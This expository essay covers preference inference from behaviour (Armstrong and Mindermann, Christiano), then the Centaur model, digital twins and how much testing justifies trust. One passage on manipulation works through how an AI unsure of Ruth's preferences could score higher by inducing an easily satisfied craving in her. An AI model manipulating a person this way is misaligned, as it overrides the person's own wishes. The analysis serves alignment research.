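### Many rewards for one policy

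In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer a person's aims from their behaviour. They represent those aims as a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that many reward functions explain the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, even if the person always acts in their own best interests. For example, if every action scores zero, every policy is equally good, so that reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

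Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the scores, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which action is best. More varied observations remove other ambiguities. If Ruth walks to work over the bridge every day, she may enjoy the river or just want the shortest route. If the council opens a shorter route inland, the route she takes next will help show which.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) identifies a worse ambiguity, which arises when the person may be irrational. More observation may not remove it. The paper assumes that an AI already knows the person's complete policy, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. For simplicity, the policy gives one definite action in each situation, so suppose for now that Ruth always chooses the food bank.

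The AI has to explain the policy as the result of a planner applied to a reward function. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. Any pair that gives the right policy is a possible explanation of her behaviour, and these are three of them:

| Reading of Ruth | Reward for the food bank | Reward for the clinic | Planner | What an AI should fund for her |
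|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Choose the higher reward | The food bank |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Choose the lower reward | The clinic |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Choose the food bank whatever the rewards | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and outputs the policy, as in the indifferent reading. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

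Counting the possibilities shows why observing Ruth's choice doesn't change the estimate of her preference. If there are no ties, either the food bank or the clinic has the higher reward. There are four possible planners: always choose the food bank, always choose the clinic, choose the higher reward, and choose the lower reward. Pairing these with the two reward orderings gives eight combinations. Ruth chooses the food bank in four of them, and in two of those four she prefers the clinic. A learner that weighted all eight equally would put the chance that she prefers the food bank at 50% both before and after seeing her choice. The same holds for any number of situations, because each reward function produces a given policy under the same share of planners.

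An AI can't avoid this risk by hedging either. Suppose it loses one unit if it funds the charity Ruth doesn't want. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a unit on average whichever she prefers, and if it simply picks a charity, it may lose the whole unit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible.

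Opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour even without the absurd assumption that the person is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money, and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and she is rational in both cases. An observer could normally tell which one she has by watching her play when she knows his hand, but only by already assuming that she is roughly rational.

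### A complete policy is not enough

Christiano poses essentially the same difficulty as a challenge in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The challenge is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers this problem wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

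More behavioural data can't help, because the table already contains every answer that further recording could supply. Greater accuracy can't help either, because every reading in the table predicts Ruth perfectly, with an excess loss of zero. If her fondness for the food bank comes from a mistake about prices abroad, a perfect behavioural model will repeat the mistake with the two million pounds. To do better than Ruth, an AI needs to know which parts of her policy are mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

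He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Evolution produced human decisions through a jumble of interacting processes, and it isn't clear what a perfect version of a person would do. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue for them. Cognitive science might eventually provide a better answer, but he thinks it will more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

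Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow settings, such as driving, where people are approximately rational and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. Ruth's choice between two charities may be more like designing a city than driving, even though it looks narrow, because it depends on what she believes about poverty abroad and how much she owes her neighbours.

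### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest of the many explanations for Ruth's behaviour also fails, because the degenerate ones are about as simple as any explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a billion bits long. A program for a planner and reward function that together produce this policy can't be much shorter, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy. The three readings in the table are all within a few lines of this minimum, because each can be built from the policy. The indifferent reading uses the policy itself as the planner and zero as the reward. The rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational reading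 negates that reward and picks the action with the lowest.

Reversing signs is also a problem for sensible explanations. If a planner and reward function describe Ruth well, we can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same. The new pair is at most slightly longer, but an AI that adopted its reward function would work against everything Ruth wants.

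If the two minus signs make the program only 10 bits longer, a simplicity prior still favours the version without them by about 1,000 to 1. But the shorter version may not be the sensible one. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth works out how much suffering each option would leave in the world and chooses the option with the least. If the AI takes the program's score to be her reward, it will conclude that she wants more suffering but is very bad at causing it. The sensible reading, that she wants less suffering, has to add a minus sign, so the prior would count against it.

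Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent reading takes about as long to run as the policy, because its planner never uses the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings in the table. But an explanation that treats Ruth as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest could still meet that requirement.

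Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased Ruth is in every situation. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to state how large this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and in a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, some people changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument for the other answer. A particular explanation of Ruth would have to settle all such questions, and her policy may not contain the information needed to do that.

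This last claim is only a conjecture, and it faces a good objection. A sensible explanation may well be long, but the prior compares its length with that of the alternatives. If Ruth's brain contains something like goals and a process that pursues them, the shortest program for her policy might consist of exactly those two parts. Each degenerate reading contains the policy, so its shortest version would include the same two parts plus a little extra. The prior would then favour the sensible explanation.

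The second part of the objection compares preferences with physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could also explain the same events with an empty universe as the initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens, or with a full list of events as the initial conditions and a law that does nothing. These alternatives don't seem to make physicists doubt that simplicity helps them find the real laws. Physicists haven't found all of those laws yet either, so the long failure to find a formula for human preferences is weak evidence that none exists.

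The reply is that physicists are mainly trying to predict events, and anyone with enough data and computing power could do that without dividing the explanation in two. Separating Ruth's preferences from her mistakes is a further step, which requires the sensible explanation to list which of her choices are mistakes. If no short calculation produces that list from her policy, the explanation must be longer than the policy by roughly the length of the list. For a list of a million bits, the degenerate readings would be 2^1,000,000 times more probable under the prior. But the objector can fairly answer that the dispute is about whether such a short calculation exists.

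Neither side has proved its case about length. The objection works only if the shortest program for Ruth divides neatly into what she wants and how she pursues it, which seems unlikely. A brain has habits, reflexes, cravings and principles, and a short program for it would presumably have many parts. Someone would still have to decide whether a craving for cigarettes is part of what Ruth wants or something that gets in the way of it.

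### Adding assumptions about rationality

Since neither more data nor simplicity separates preferences from mistakes, researchers add assumptions about the planner. A common one is *noisy rationality*, under which a person usually chooses the better option and makes more mistakes when the options are close. If R is the reward for each charity and β measures how reliably Ruth follows her rewards, then

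ln(P(food bank) / P(clinic)) = β × (R(food bank) − R(clinic)).

In the original record, Ruth chose the food bank 90% of the time, so the left side is ln 9, or about 2.2. The data determine only the product on the right, so she may care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. Suppose she also picks the food bank over a donkey sanctuary 99% of the time, which gives ln 99, or about 4.6. If β is the same for both questions, she prefers the food bank to the sanctuary about twice as strongly as she prefers it to the clinic. The model then predicts that she would choose the clinic over the sanctuary 92% of the time.

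A researcher could test that prediction, but success wouldn't show that the model's rewards are in the right order. Reversing the rewards and assuming a planner that prefers lower ones gives the same prediction of 92%.

Someone can rank the three charities without knowing β, but they would need it to weigh Ruth's wishes against her sister's, because that depends on how much each of them cares. For several kinds of data, Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out which changes to a reward function no amount of that data could reveal, and when those changes matter for the intended use of the result.

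A wrong assumption about the planner is more dangerous. Suppose the learner allows for only two possibilities, that Ruth prefers the food bank or that she prefers the clinic, and assumes she chooses the one she prefers 90% of the time. After 36 choices of the food bank and 4 of the clinic, the odds are 9^32 to 1 in favour of the food bank, or about 3 × 10^30 to 1. If she actually prefers the clinic but is wrong about prices abroad, the learner assigns near-certainty to a false conclusion because its model doesn't include that kind of mistake. Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even very mild differences between a person's real planner and the assumed one can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

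Richer planners can reduce the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. A system using this model can recognise a person's goal even when they fail to reach it, so it could step in and help. The method depends on researchers specifying the form of the planner in advance, so it would not detect a bias that they left out.

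Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational and which rewards are plausible. People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Most would say that someone who pays more for a chocolate because it tastes better is acting on a preference, while someone who pays more because of the digits in an identity number is not. Since observation alone can't support this distinction, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must start with some shared assumptions. They hope a small set of these would be enough to infer the rest from data.

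Predicting someone's choices well would not show that anyone had found the right set of preferences. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts two reasons for describing somebody as having preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended doing so to predict what they will do. The other reason is to satisfy their preferences, and the description that best helps someone do that for Ruth may not be the one that predicts her behaviour most efficiently.

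The difference matters when an AI can influence the person. Ruth's complete policy includes what she would do after seeing a misleading advertisement for vitamins. If she buys them, she may now want vitamins, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisement led her to act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the advertiser has overridden her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her policy serves her reward function badly.

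An AI that is unsure between these explanations may have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose it could score 0.5 by serving her ordinary preferences. Inducing a craving that is very easy to satisfy would instead score 1 if the craving counts as a real preference, and 0.499 if only her ordinary preferences count. Even if the AI gives the craving only a 1% chance of counting, the expected score from manipulating her is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, which is higher than 0.5.

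A gentler way of influencing Ruth would be to give her both charities' accounts to read and then ask her again. If she switched to the clinic, her earlier choices might have rested on a mistake, or the accounts might have misled her. The switch fits both explanations equally well. Preferring the first, as most people would, means assuming that Ruth chooses better when she is better informed. This assumption about her planner is very plausible, but no record of her choices could establish it.

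## How well models trained on human choices predict

A model can predict what people do without specifying what they want. The most ambitious models of this kind have learned from millions of recorded choices. Judging their accuracy requires an estimate of the best predictions any model could make.

### The best score available

The *noise ceiling* is the best score that any model could reach, given that people answer the same question differently on different occasions. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting share prices from past returns but extremely weak for predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose a measure called *completeness*, which compares a model's improvement over a naive guess with the largest improvement possible:

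completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

Suppose the naive guess gives each of Ruth's charities a 50% chance. Its average loss is 1 bit per form, compared with 0.469 bits for her true policy. The model that gives the food bank a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.637 bits, so its completeness is (1 − 0.637) / (1 − 0.469), or 68%.

Nobody knows the true policy, so researchers estimate the lowest achievable error. Fudenberg and colleagues do this with a lookup table. They split the data into ten parts, find the best single prediction for each distinct question in nine of them, and test those predictions on the tenth. With enough answers to every question, no model with the same inputs can predict noticeably better than the table. The method doesn't work if most questions come up only once or twice, as they would in a record of someone's daily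 life.

By this measure, prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, is 95% complete at predicting how much people think a lottery is worth. You could not tell this from its mean squared error of 67.38 alone. The best model that Fudenberg and colleagues tested for predicting how people go wrong when they try to make up random sequences is only 24% complete. There is also very little to predict in such sequences. An earlier version of the paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), puts the lowest achievable error between 0.2419 and 0.2433 in three settings, including baseball umpires' calls. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so even the best possible model would remove only about 3% of the error.

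Completeness depends on what information the model is given about each case. If 600 of the thousand donors in the earlier example always chose the food bank and 400 the clinic, a model with no information about individual donors could be 100% complete and still have a log loss of 0.97 bits per decision. The 95% for prospect theory is also relative to the information the theory uses, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict what Ruth in particular would pay for a lottery ticket.

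Fudenberg and colleagues mention another way to score a theory, proposed by Ido Erev and colleagues in 2007. The score is the number of earlier answers someone would have to average to predict the next answer as well as the theory does. The squared error of an average of n answers exceeds the unavoidable error by a fraction 1/n, so a theory whose error is 5% above that minimum scores 20. Anyone who already has a hundred answers to the same question would predict better by averaging them than by using the theory.

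### Networks trained on gambles

For a long time, psychologists had too little data to train large neural networks on human choices. In 2019, David Bourgin and colleagues partly overcame this by training a network first on choices simulated by an existing cognitive model and then on a smaller set of human choices. The simulated choices acted as a prior, so the network began with roughly the behaviour psychologists expected and needed human data only to correct it.

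Larger data sets made this less necessary. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reviews several examples. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles, and it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It learned the same S-shaped curve for the value of money as prospect theory, but it also showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on its context in ways that no theory had described. Another group trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players in the game 4-in-a-row, and found systematic errors in a model of how people plan.

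In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on the large online set of gambles did not predict choices well in laboratory data collected by other researchers. Online participants' choices were closer to 50–50 than those in the laboratory, even when one gamble was plainly better, which suggested that the online choices were noisier. For example, suppose people in a laboratory pick the better gamble 95% of the time, and online participants do the same except that they click at random on one problem in five. Online participants would then pick the better gamble 86% of the time. A model that learned this rate perfectly would have an excess loss of 0.06 bits per choice on the laboratory data, six times the earlier target of 0.01 bits, and more online data wouldn't reduce it.

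### Centaur

All of these networks covered a single kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained one model, Centaur, on data from 160 psychological experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 choices each. The experiments include memory tests, learning to sort objects into categories, and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment as text. Each record covers one person's whole session in order, so when Centaur predicts a choice, it can use everything that person has done in the experiment so far.

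The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They left all of these unchanged and added a small set of new ones, called an adapter, equal to 0.15% of the total, or roughly 105 million. Training adjusted the adapter to give higher probabilities to the choices people had actually made, and ignored the model's predictions of the rest of the text. It took about five days on one graphics processor and went through the data once. Longer training led to overfitting, in which a model gets better at predicting the people it was trained on and worse at predicting everyone else.

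For the main test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models designed for particular tasks. They also ran tests on three experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table gives the average log loss per response, converted to bits.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
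| New people in familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.63 bits is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur had a lower loss than the cognitive model in every experiment but one. This is a substantial improvement for a single model, given that psychologists had designed the cognitive models for particular tasks.

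The comparison gives Centaur one advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the training participants and then applied it to new people. Centaur's predictions can adapt to a person's earlier choices, as in the example of the thousand donors, whereas a cognitive model with shared parameters can adapt only in the ways its designers built in. Fitting the cognitive models to each new person's early choices might have closed part of the gap.

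Some of the new tasks are closer to those in Psych-101 than others. In the task in the second row of the table, people chose a vehicle that usually took them to a particular place, then chose again there in the hope of a reward. Psych-101 contains this task with spaceships and planets, and the test version used magic carpets instead. The new bandit task had three options, while Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. The cognitive model did badly on the three-option task, with a loss not far below the 1.58 bits expected from pure guessing. But its parameters had been fitted to a two-option task, so this result is weak evidence of how well a cognitive model designed for three options would do.

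Logical reasoning was the most demanding test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded such studies from Psych-101. The questions were based on the American law school admission test. Centaur's loss of 2.38 bits corresponds to a probability of 19% for each response people gave, compared with 15% for Llama. The admission test's questions normally have five possible answers, so guessing evenly would give 20%, though the average loss may also include other kinds of response. Training on other experiments clearly helped, but Centaur is still far from predicting how a person will reason. It also did well on six other tasks, including moral decisions and economic games.

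A harder test lets the model run on its own choices instead of correcting it after each one. This matters for proposals like Christiano's, where nobody would be there to correct it. In a two-option bandit task, Centaur's simulated participants earned an average of 54.12 points and real ones 52.78. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever paid off last time, and others mix the two, and the simulated participants showed a similar spread. These results are encouraging, but they compare groups, and a simulation could match the whole spread of human strategies without showing which one Ruth would use. Sessions of this kind also last minutes or hours rather than years.

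Centaur can also help researchers find simpler models. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings by four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. The explanation it generated was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a program, this rule scored 181.7 on a standard measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. Where Centaur did much better, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7. This short formula predicts as well as Centaur, but that doesn't establish that people compute the average.

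### Whether Centaur uses the question

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praise Psych-101 but argue that Centaur has not been severely tested. They say it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone changes an experiment slightly or gives it absurd instructions. Cathleen O'Grady reported in *Science* that in one of these tests Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually recall about seven. Bowers and colleagues are mainly concerned with psychological theory, but an error like this is also a failure of prediction, because Ruth's policy includes how she would respond if someone read her 256 digits, and she would not repeat them all correctly.

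Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of choices and pays little attention to the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They made three altered versions of each record:

- one without the task instructions
- one with nothing but the person's earlier choices
- one that replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever came before or after

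When Centaur was given only the earlier choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. In the other two versions, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to output J is less informative than it looks, because the altered record still contained the real person's key presses, many of which were not J. A careful reader would soon conclude that this person was ignoring the order and stop predicting J. The version with only earlier choices is better evidence that sequences of choices alone carry a lot of information in some tasks. But people do repeat themselves, so a good model of them should use this. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original records than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

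Oh and Gobet studied this more thoroughly by training fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then removing information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. For example, if guessing has a loss of 1 bit and a model has a loss of 0.70 with the full record and 0.75 with a reduced one, its advantage falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so 83% remains. The averages below are for eight of the models.

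| What the record contains | Advantage that survives |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" instead of what people saw and the results they got | −12% |
| Only the earlier choices | −26% |

The small effect of removing the instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. About three quarters of the total drop comes from removing the details of what people saw and were told. Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone is not enough to explain the models' accuracy.

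That conclusion is right about these trained models, but it doesn't show how much a model could predict from choice history alone. The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. Since a model with no useful information could still guess, the placeholders, which were unlike anything in the models' training, must have made their predictions worse. Measuring how well earlier choices alone predict later ones would require training a model on records that contain only those choices. The tests also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about Centaur.

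A further experiment shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each set of three was independent of the others, so the order shouldn't matter, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In another task, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling those trials changed the predictions considerably, as it should. So the models had picked up something about the structure of at least these two tasks.

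In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, an independent group (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies of how programmers read code, a field far from its training. Participants did tasks such as saying what a piece of code would output or rating how readable it was. Centaur's predictions were closer than Llama's to the distribution of human responses. Centaur also depended less on a person's earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task, the opposite of what we would expect if training on Psych-101 had mainly taught it to exploit sequences. Almost half of the roughly 25,000 responses were readability ratings from a single study, so the evidence is less varied than nine studies might suggest.

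### Predicting without a mechanism

Some critics accept that Centaur predicts well but object to what people infer from this. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. No established theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think that a model like Centaur could learn to reproduce data with these patterns as easily as real human data, so its success doesn't show why people behave in one way and not another.

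This objection is decisive for a process model, because matching human behaviour (weak equivalence) doesn't establish that the model uses the same process (strong equivalence). It matters less for a behavioural model trained only on true data, even if that model could also have learned false data. But it does matter for predicting experiments that nobody has done. A theory that excludes improving memories makes a prediction about them, whereas Centaur has only its training and whatever Llama learned from text.

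Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did different experiments. People saw pictures and had to respond in time, while Centaur processes a written description. In one Psych-101 task, 463 people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Much of the difficulty is in stopping quickly, which a written version doesn't reproduce. Binz and colleagues haven't given the written versions to people, so nobody knows whether people would respond to them as they did to the originals. If they wouldn't, Centaur has learned to predict behaviour in the real experiments from descriptions of them, and its predictions could fail when the description is of something that wasn't in its training data.

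Another criticism is that training on human choices may have been unnecessary. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave five general language models information about the rewards in the spaceship task, without training them on human choices. The models' losses ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 bits per decision. Centaur's published loss on the magic-carpet version is 0.74, and the cognitive model's is 0.88. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that systems with no claim to human-like processes can come close to Centaur's results.

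The experiment is too weak to support much of this. It covered only 300 decisions per model, and the researchers describe the comparison with Centaur as approximate. They estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, but they had set the models to give their most likely answer, which makes repeated answers a poor guide to probabilities. A more serious problem is that they gave the models information about the reward on the current trial, which a fair forecast would leave out because a real participant learns it only after choosing. When the researchers removed this information in a control experiment, the losses for two of the models rose to 0.97 and 0.99 bits, almost the same as tossing a coin.

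Da Pelo and colleagues' argument about response times is more convincing. Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur is less certain what they will choose, and that Centaur's uncertainty accounts for response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' does. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated only from Centaur's choice probabilities. People are slower when a choice is close, so any model with accurate probabilities would give the same result. The response times therefore confirm that Centaur's probabilities are good, but they aren't separate evidence that it shares any steps with human thought.

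### More data and larger models

A model doesn't need to be as large as Centaur to match its accuracy, at least on the experiments Centaur was trained on. Oh and Gobet matched their own copy of Centaur with much smaller models. With a small adapter (the set of new parameters that training adjusts), they needed a model of 8 billion parameters, but with an adapter eight times as large they needed only 0.6 billion, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size.

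The results were very different for 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives losses in bits. These losses aren't comparable with Centaur's in the earlier table, because Oh and Gobet averaged over experiments instead of over responses.

| | New people in familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Range across eight trained models | 0.73 to 0.77 | 1.14 to 1.49 |
| Best model without training on Psych-101 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
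| Gain from a tenfold larger Qwen model, after training | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a tenfold larger Llama model, after training | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In familiar experiments, all fourteen trained models predicted choices better than the best untrained model, Qwen3-14B, a general language model not trained on Psych-101, and their size made little difference. Only three of them beat it in new experiments. There, the bigger model's broader knowledge was more useful for prediction than most of the smaller models' training on millions of human choices.

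Extra data of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. Oh and Gobet trained their largest model on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the amount four times until they had used all of it. The doublings reduced the loss by 0.023, 0.019, 0.013 and 0.012 bits, each gain on average about a fifth smaller than the one before. If this trend continued, unlimited data from the same experiments would reduce the loss by only about another 0.04 bits. Getting within 0.01 bits of that limit would take about 90 times as much data as Psych-101, or nearly a billion choices.

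Four rounded figures can't support a precise forecast, but they do show that this model's gains shrink more slowly than the formula for an ideal learner predicts. Under that formula, excess loss falls in proportion to K/n, so each doubling of the data halves the excess loss and brings half the gain of the previous doubling. The last small improvements therefore take more data than the formula suggests.

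A model may stop improving because it has reached the noise ceiling, because it has learned all it can from a narrow task, or because its design limits it. A model can plateau very quickly on a narrow task. Suppose all of Ruth's forms are alike and a model only has to estimate how often she ticks the food bank. After n forms its excess loss is about 0.72/n bits, so it falls to about 0.01 bits after 72 forms. The model is then practically at the noise ceiling for that form, but it has learned nothing about what she would do with an inheritance.

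The reason models level off on Psych-101 is less clear. Lack of size can't be the main reason, since models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters score nearly the same. Noise is a natural explanation, and Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for experiments in the training data. But a model's score shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about machine-learning benchmarks in general. A lookup table would estimate the ceiling more directly, but it requires repeated histories, and in many of these experiments each choice follows a long history that almost never repeats.

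The design of the models could also be responsible. They are all the same broad type of neural network, and Oh and Gobet trained each one by adding an adapter to a fixed language model. Larger adapters still helped somewhat. A model of 0.6 billion parameters with the largest adapter did slightly better than one of 14 billion with the smallest, which wouldn't happen if both had already reached the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this kind of training can't extract.

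On new experiments, larger models were still getting better, so those results hadn't reached a ceiling. The limit seems to be the range of tasks in the training data, but nobody has yet measured how quickly predictions would improve as that range widened. When Oh and Gobet reduced the amount of data, they kept some participants from all 160 experiments, so their figures measure the value of adding participants to the same experiments. The value of adding another kind of experiment matters much more for predicting a decision unlike any on record.

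### Models of one person

Psych-101 can't show how well a model would learn one person's behaviour across different parts of life, because it doesn't link a person's records across experiments. Someone who took part in a gambling experiment and a memory experiment would appear in the data as two people. Binz and colleagues say they want to add facts such as age and personality to future versions. Oh and Gobet argue that researchers also need data in which the same people complete many different tasks.

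In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own earlier answers.

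This ratio is easy to misread because it doesn't subtract what a much simpler model would score. Models given only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics scored 71% on the same scale. If those models are the naive guess and people's own consistency is the best possible score, the completeness of the interview models is (85 − 71) / (100 − 71), or 48%. A two-hour interview therefore closed about half of the gap left by a few demographic facts. That is impressive for so little data, since a transcript of around 6,500 words contains only about 32,000 bits at one bit per character.

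A model can predict people's choices more accurately than they repeat them. If Ruth ticks the food bank 90% of the time, two of her forms will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts the food bank is right 90% of the time, so its score relative to her consistency is 110%. A model that scored 100% could therefore still improve. But some people will really have changed their minds in the two weeks, and no model based on the first interview could predict that.

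Most of the interview seems to have added little. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript at random, the score on the survey fell only from 85% to 79%. Participants also played economic games, in which they decided how to share money or whether to trust someone with it. The researchers found no clear evidence that models given the interviews predicted these decisions better than models given only demographic facts. This is a reason for caution about predicting Ruth's donations, because dividing money is closer to her choice than answering an opinion survey is.

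Language models that answer as particular people, called "digital twins", have given similar results with different kinds of data. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from about 2,000 Americans. Their twins predicted answers they hadn't been given with about 72% accuracy, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. The ratio is 88%, close to Park's.

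A larger test by many of the same researchers was less favourable. They ran 19 new studies on people and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. A model can have high accuracy despite a low correlation. If 90 people in 100 would help a neighbour, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 90% of the time but can't identify any of the ten who would refuse.

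Adding detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at predicting how people differ from each other, but hardly better at predicting a particular person's exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, which suggests that the twins tended to give typical answers. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This is roughly what one would expect of models trained mostly on other people's records, which help least in predicting unusual views.

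## How much testing would justify trust

A model that predicts 72% of people's survey answers could help a market researcher, but it should not be trusted to decide who gets someone's inheritance. Whether a model deserves trust therefore depends on what it is used for. Anyone who claims that a model is trustworthy should say which situations it will be used in, what counts as an error, what error rate is tolerable, and how confident the user needs to be that the true rate is no higher.

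For Ruth's post, the claim might be, with 95% confidence, that the model departs from her usual choice of charity in fewer than one in a thousand appeals. The word "usual" is needed because Ruth herself sometimes ticks the other box.

### Three thousand tests without an error

Suppose the model's true error rate on these appeals is p. The chance that it gets n independent tests right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The user can reject any error rate that would make such a perfect run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

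(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if the model makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the user can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million error-free tests. If Ruth answered a question every ten seconds while awake, 3,000 questions would take her a little over eight hours, and 3 million would take about 17 months.

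As with the bounds on learning, extra confidence takes relatively few extra tests. For a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled, the 3 becomes 13.8. A single error doesn't rule out trust either, since one error in 4,700 tests supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

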